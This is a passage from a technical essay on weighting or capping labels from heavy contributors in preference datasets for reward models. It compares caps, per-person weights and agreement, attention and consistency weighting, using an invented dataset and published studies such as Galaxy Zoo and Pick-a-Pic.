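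These results apply only partly to preference datasets. A developer who isn't promising privacy adds no noise, so the main reason for a cap in this research doesn't hold. Taste variance still gives some reason for one, because a cap also reduces how far one person's peculiar taste can move the average.

The two fields also disagree about what counts as an error. Amin and colleagues treat the full dataset as the truth, so a cap introduces bias by under-representing active users. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) likewise aims to estimate the average over all records, in which someone with 280 records counts 70 times as much as someone with four. For a developer who wants each person to count once, the full dataset already over-represents active users. A cap of 40, which removes 2,400 labels from the invented dataset, therefore adds bias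 by the first standard and reduces it by the second.

Both positions assume that heavy contributors differ from other people, since otherwise removing some of their labels would not introduce bias. Amin and colleagues write that highly active users "often behave quite differently from occasional users", but they offer this as a reason for caution and don't measure it.

Limits are harder to apply when several people share one training example. An OpenAssistant conversation can contain a prompt from one volunteer and replies from several others, each with their own limit. *It's My Data Too* (2025) notes that a method that keeps as many such examples as possible will probably favour those with fewer people. In OpenAssistant, it would favour conversations among two or three volunteers over those among many, which would be a poor result for a project seeking breadth. In the paper's experiments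 with transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, reducing the noise added for privacy mattered more than avoiding this bias. With logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, which mattered more depended on the task.

### Reward models trained under a cap

Published comparisons of reward models trained with and without a cap per person are hard to find. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) covers a related subject, applying differential privacy to everything one user contributes, with the prompts and answers treated as public and only the user's choices as private. But its definitions assume that every user gives the same number of labels, so the uneven participation that would make a cap necessary doesn't arise.

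Running the comparison on Pick-a-Pic would take little compute. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight A100 chips, and three runs with different random starting points gave nearly the same accuracy. Researchers could train versions with at most 1,000, 100 and 10 judgements from each user, and compare each one with a version trained on an equal number of judgements drawn at random from all users. As in the experiment proposed for OpenAssistant, the random version would separate the effect of the cap from the effect of having less data. In the invented dataset, a random 7,600 labels would leave B at about 56.8%, while the 7,600 labels left after a cap of 40 per person put it at 43.2%.

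The existing test set has only 500 judgements, so an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of two percentage points. The effect of a cap on a real dataset could easily be smaller than that. To detect it, researchers would have to set aside several thousand judgements from users who supplied none of the training data, and Pick-a-Pic has only 6,394 users.

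## Does weighting labels work better than discarding them?

A cap of 40 labels per person counts the fortieth label in full and ignores the forty-first. Weighting keeps every label but makes each one count for less as the person's total grows. The developer multiplies each label's loss by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. A reward model trained this way converges to the weighted share of labels that favour a style, just as pooled training converges to the unweighted share.

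### Weights based on how much a person contributed

Let n be the number of labels a person gave. A developer could use any of these rules:

- Equal weight per person: each label counts 1/n, so everyone's labels add up to 1.
- Square-root weight: each label counts 1/√n, so a person's labels add up to √n. Someone with four times as many labels has twice the influence.
- Variance-minimising weight: each label counts 1/(n + r), so a person's labels add up to n/(n + r). Here r is label noise divided by taste variance.

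With the variances assumed for the invented dataset, r = 0.20 / 0.04 = 5. The table compares these rules with pooled training and two caps. As before, B's share is for the case where all ten heavy contributors and 40% of everyone else prefer the long style B.

| Rule | Weight of the ten heavy contributors | B's share | Standard error, unrelated tastes | Standard error, identical tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
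| Pooled training | 28% | 56.8% | 2.0 points | 0.49 points |
| Cap of 40 | 5.3% | 43.2% | 1.2 points | 0.56 points |
| Cap of 7 | 1.6% | 41.0% | 0.94 points | 0.75 points |
| Square-root weight | 6.6% | 44.0% | 0.97 points | 0.61 points |
| n/(n + 5) | 2.0% | 41.2% | 0.90 points | 0.68 points |
| Equal weight per person | 1.0% | 40.6% | 0.92 points | 0.74 points |

The variance-minimising weight follows from the earlier formula for the variance of a person's average, T + L/n, where T is the taste variance and L the label noise. When an analyst combines independent estimates, the error is smallest if each counts in inverse proportion to its variance. The inverse is

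1 / (T + L/n) = (1/T) × n / (n + r), with r = L/T

The factor 1/T is the same for everyone, so it drops out.

This weight gradually caps each person's influence. A person's total is 0.17 after one label, 0.44 after four, 0.50 after five, 0.89 after 40 and 0.98 after 280, and it never reaches 1. Going from 40 labels to 280 adds about a tenth to someone's influence, whereas pooled training would multiply it by seven. The value of r sets how quickly the total levels off, since a person with r labels has half the maximum weight. If r is zero, everyone counts equally, and as r grows very large, the rule approaches pooled training.

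Weighting works slightly better than the best cap here. A cap of seven discards 5,700 of the 10,000 labels, yet its standard error is only 0.04 points higher than with n/(n + 5) weighting. The gap widens to 0.07 points if everyone has the same taste, because every discarded label would then have been useful.

The variance-minimising rule also assumes that activity and taste are unrelated. When the heavy contributors share a taste, the rule estimates B's support at 41.2%, 0.6 points above the true value. Weighting each person equally removes that bias and raises the standard error by only 0.02 points, so I would choose equal weights for this dataset.

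Equal weights per person would be worse for a dataset with many one-time visitors, because a single label has a variance of 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, more than five times that of a regular contributor's average over 40 labels. Suppose 500 new visitors leave one label each. Under equal weights, the standard error rises from 0.92 points to 0.96. Under n/(n + 5), each newcomer gets a weight of one sixth, and the error falls from 0.90 points to 0.84. The difference could matter a good deal on a site like Chatbot Arena, where the average identifier in the 2024 log cast 3.7 votes.

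Weighting keeps labels that a cap would discard, along with their prompts. In the earlier Slovenian example, one person gave 280 of the 300 labels, and a cap of 4 left only 24. Weights of 1/(n + 5) keep all 300, and the standard error for the speakers' average taste is 11 points, compared with 12 under the cap. If the labels record grammar, on which all speakers agree, the error is 7.6 points with these weights, 10 under the cap, and 2.8 when every label counts equally. Without taste variance, r is infinite, so pooled training is the right choice for grammar. The best value of r therefore depends on the question as well as the crowd, and a single value will be wrong for some questions.

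None of the volunteer projects described earlier is known to weight labels by how much each contributor gave. The closest practice is in Pick-a-Pic, where Kirstain and colleagues weight examples by prompt frequency when averaging the loss over each batch of 128. Counting how often each user occurs, instead of each prompt, would give each person equal weight.

Uneven weights make training noisier, because a few examples account for much of each batch's total weight. With equal weight per person in the invented dataset, a batch of 128 labels would give about as much information as 56 equally weighted ones. A developer could use larger batches, or build each batch by picking people at random and taking one label from each.

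### Estimating r

Taste variance can be estimated from how often labels agree. In the invented dataset, two labels from the same person agree 60% of the time, and two labels from different people agree 52% of the time. Half of that difference, 0.04, is the taste variance. A single label's total variance is 0.24, so the remaining 0.20 is label noise.

Someone with 280 labels supplies 39,060 pairs of labels, while someone with four supplies six. If the analyst pools all the pairs, 84% come from the ten heavy contributors, so the result mostly describes those ten people. It is better to calculate an agreement rate for each person and then average those rates.

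On real data, each label concerns a different pair of outputs, so the analyst also has to choose a feature to compare, such as which answer was longer. This gives an r for length, which may differ from the r for formatting or tone.

Showing someone the same comparison twice measures label noise more directly. If people change their answer 40% of the time, the label noise is half of that, or 0.20. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. An annotator would need roughly 190 to 400 labels to get that many repeats, and only the heavy contributors in the invented dataset would come close. But r describes the whole crowd, so a project could estimate it by combining a few repeats from each of many people.

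Another option is to train models with several values of r and keep the one that best predicts the choices of new people, counting each person once. The estimate of r doesn't have to be precise. If the true value is 5, using 1 raises the standard error from 0.90 points to 0.92, and using 20 raises it to 0.96.

### Weighting by agreement

The longest record of quality weighting comes from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies in photographs. *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) set each user's weight to the average share of votes that matched their own, scaled so that the mean weight was one. This gave more influence to users who tended to agree with others and less to those who didn't.

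*Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) lowered some volunteers' weights but no longer raised any. The researchers scored each volunteer's consistency by comparing each of their votes with the share of all votes for the same answer and averaging the results. They reduced the weights of the lowest scorers, then repeated the calculation with the new weights. About 95% of volunteers kept a weight of 1, and about 1% ended up below 0.01.

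Later catalogues used similar rules, usually with little effect on the results. For images from the Hubble telescope, *Galaxy Zoo* (2016) reports a minimal overall change, although the method filtered out people who clicked at random or maliciously. In another *Galaxy Zoo* (2016) paper, on the CANDELS survey of distant galaxies, 83% of volunteers had full weight after five rounds. About 4% had a consistency below 0.5, which gave them a weight of roughly 0.2 or less.

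Most of the benefit of weighting seems to have come from reducing the influence of a few volunteers. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) attributes the largest change to reduced weights for rare volunteers who reported every galaxy as an artifact, meaning a flaw in the image. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) adds that these volunteers had each made hundreds of classifications, but its own catalogue uses no volunteer weights. A project could look for such people directly and remove them without changing anyone else's influence.

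*Radio Galaxy Zoo*, which asks volunteers to match radio signals with galaxies, gave some volunteers' classifications extra weight. *Radio Galaxy Zoo Data Release 1* (2024) compares maximum weights of 5, 10 and 20. The researchers chose 5 because higher values raised consensus little or not at all. But giving more weight to any group whose members tend to agree also raises consensus, so higher consensus doesn't show that the classifications became more accurate.

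Quality weights are least reliable for occasional contributors. In *PHAT Stellar Cluster Survey. II. Andromeda Project Cluster Catalog* (2015), for which volunteers searched images of the Andromeda galaxy for star clusters, the researchers note that fewer classifications per person make every estimate of ability noisier and leave more people without one. They also warn that weighted catalogues tend to resemble the data used to calibrate the weights.

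### How agreement weights silence minorities

The first Galaxy Zoo paper warned that people can agree on a wrong classification. On questions of taste, agreement measures only how common someone's taste is among the people counted, not how accurate their labels are.

Suppose a developer applies the 2008 rule to the invented dataset, and everyone always picks the style they prefer. B has 56.8% of the labels, so contributors who prefer B get a weight of 0.568 and those who prefer A get 0.432. Reweighting raises B's share to 63%. If the developer keeps recalculating the weights from the new shares, B rises to 69%, then 75%, and eventually 100%. The 594 people who prefer A end up with no influence, even though they are most of the crowd, because ten people gave B its initial majority of labels.

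If the developer first gives each person equal weight, B starts at 40.6%, falls to 32% after one round, and then heads towards zero, so this time the 406 people who prefer B lose their influence. Agreement weighting increases the share of whichever side starts ahead, so the developer still has to decide how much each person should count.

A rule that only reduces weights has the same problem when tastes are divided. Under the CANDELS rule, the contributors who prefer A would have a consistency of 0.432 in the first round, and so a weight of about 0.2 or less. Galaxy Zoo mostly avoided this because most volunteers agreed about most galaxies. Real preference data would fall between these cases, since people who disagree about length may still agree about factual errors.

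Checking annotators against an expert has a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how many labels a company must check to tell a careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the company needed to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the checker knew how the whole population would vote on each pair. Most pairs in those datasets were close calls, so even a careful annotator would often disagree with the checker.

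They propose checking annotators against themselves. The annotator labels some comparisons twice, and the rate at which the two labels match is

1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

where η is the share of labels that get careful attention, and δ measures how often even a careful annotator's second answer is no better than a guess. With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the labels match 86% of the time. A person with unusual but stable taste passes this test, while agreement weighting would penalise them. The test also passes a person, or a script, that always picks the longer answer.

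### Weighting by attention

*Users as Annotators* describes a method for sites where users write their own prompts, so that the site can't easily repeat questions or plant ones with known answers. Each pair of answers comes from two models of different strength. If attentive users would pick the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

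With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The researchers estimate attentiveness with an algorithm that repeatedly infers each user's attentiveness from their choices and the current estimates for the whole crowd, then updates the crowd estimates from the inferred values.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Chatbots trained only on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive did better than chatbots trained on everyone. On one set of prompts, filtering raised the win rate against the original chatbot from 63% to 67% with one mix of users and from 58% to 64% with another. On a second set, the win rate rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%, respectively. But when both answers came from the same model,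 the win rate stayed at 59% with filtering. Filtering by each user's true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

The simulated users all had the same number of labels, so the experiment doesn't cover uneven contributions. Like other checks on individuals, the method could infer little about someone from only four labels.

It also can't fully separate taste from inattention. In the researchers' example, an attentive user whose prompts lead them to prefer the stronger model 60% of the time looks exactly like a user who would prefer it every time but pays attention to only a fifth of their choices. To avoid this problem, the researchers assume in their analysis and most of their experiments that μ is known and the same for everyone. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers would then look careless, and the filter could remove them. The researchers suggest grouping users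 or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails.

### Weighting by consistency

Weighting people by consistency can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset as well as its noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything the person had rated. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across themes.

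The less consistent annotators were also more permissive. The correlation between the ratio and a person's average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half therefore makes a dataset stricter about harm, even if the developer only meant to reduce noise.

This filtering reportedly changed 18.6% of majority verdicts, but that figure may overstate its effect. In a simulation described in an appendix, the researchers drew five annotators at a time and took the majority verdict. Compared with using all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the percentage was calculated this way, removing inconsistent annotators alone changed about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes could also be chance, because using a random half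 of the annotators might change close verdicts.

Careful judgement can count as inconsistency in this ratio. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 may be a better judge than someone who rates every privacy question 80, but gets a worse score because their ratings vary more within the theme.

The same paper includes a small test of weighting each person equally. In another dataset, PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer to the same prompt noticeably different scores. The average gap was 34.96 points when each case counted equally and 33.17 when each annotator counted equally. Within each category of inconsistency, the two averages differed by less than a point. Heavy contributors therefore had little effect on these averages, but the test covers only 44 cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether weighting would improve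 a reward model.

They also found no clear line between good and bad annotators, because consistency varied gradually and demographic details hardly predicted it. In PRISM, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Removing everyone with inconsistent answers would leave few people, so it is more realistic to use a consistency score to weight annotators' labels than to exclude annotators.

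### A separate model for each contributor

A developer could also learn each person's taste separately instead of averaging them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave every annotator a set of learned numbers that adjusts the model's predictions for that person. They argue that merging labels ignores under-represented groups, for example when a term that white annotators find harmless offends Black or Asian annotators. Accuracy rose by 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators each. The same annotators appeared in training and testing, so the method was not tested on new annotators.

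Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Pick-a-Pic in *Personalize at Test Time*. They trained a network to score images on 50 visual dimensions and gave each user their own weights for those dimensions. A user's reward for an image is the weighted sum of its scores. They used only the 631 users with the most image pairs, and held out 50 pairs from each for testing. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for one shared set of weights.

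The gap of almost eight points is evidence that Pick-a-Pic's heavy contributors don't all share one taste. It may overstate their differences, because a held-out pair from the same run of judgements as a training pair would share its prompt and perhaps an image. Heavy contributors could still share some preferences that set them apart from occasional users, whose choices the study didn't test.

This approach needs many labels per person. Even the least active of the 631 users had more than 60 pairs. In the invented dataset, only the ten heavy contributors have that many. The threshold also gives a rough idea of how concentrated participation in Pick-a-Pic is. The first version of its training data has 4,375 users, and those outside the top 631 had at most 70 pairs each. If Bai and colleagues counted all 583,747 judgements, the most active 14% of users supplied at least 55% of them. If a fifth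 of the judgements were ties and didn't count, the figure would be at least 44%.

To help users with little data, Bai and colleagues split each person's weights into a shared part, G, and a personal part, b. Training penalises large values of b, so a few labels can't pull a person's weights far from G. The split raised accuracy from 76.7% to 77.1%, with most of the gain among users with 21 to 60 training pairs. Among the penalty strengths they tried, accuracy peaked at a moderate one and fell by more than two points at the strongest.

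In the simpler case of estimating how often someone picks B, the same kind of penalty leads back to n/(n + r). If a person's labels favour B with an average of m and the crowd's average is G, the best estimate for that person is

G + n / (n + r) × (m − G)

With G = 0.40 and r = 5, someone who picked B four times out of four gets an estimate of 67%, and someone who picked it 280 times out of 280 gets 99%. Fitting everyone's estimates together also produces G, which is the average of people's observed rates of picking B, weighted by n/(n + r).

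A site that chooses images to suit each returning user's taste can use the personal estimates, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same style of answer has to use G, so its developer still has to choose r.
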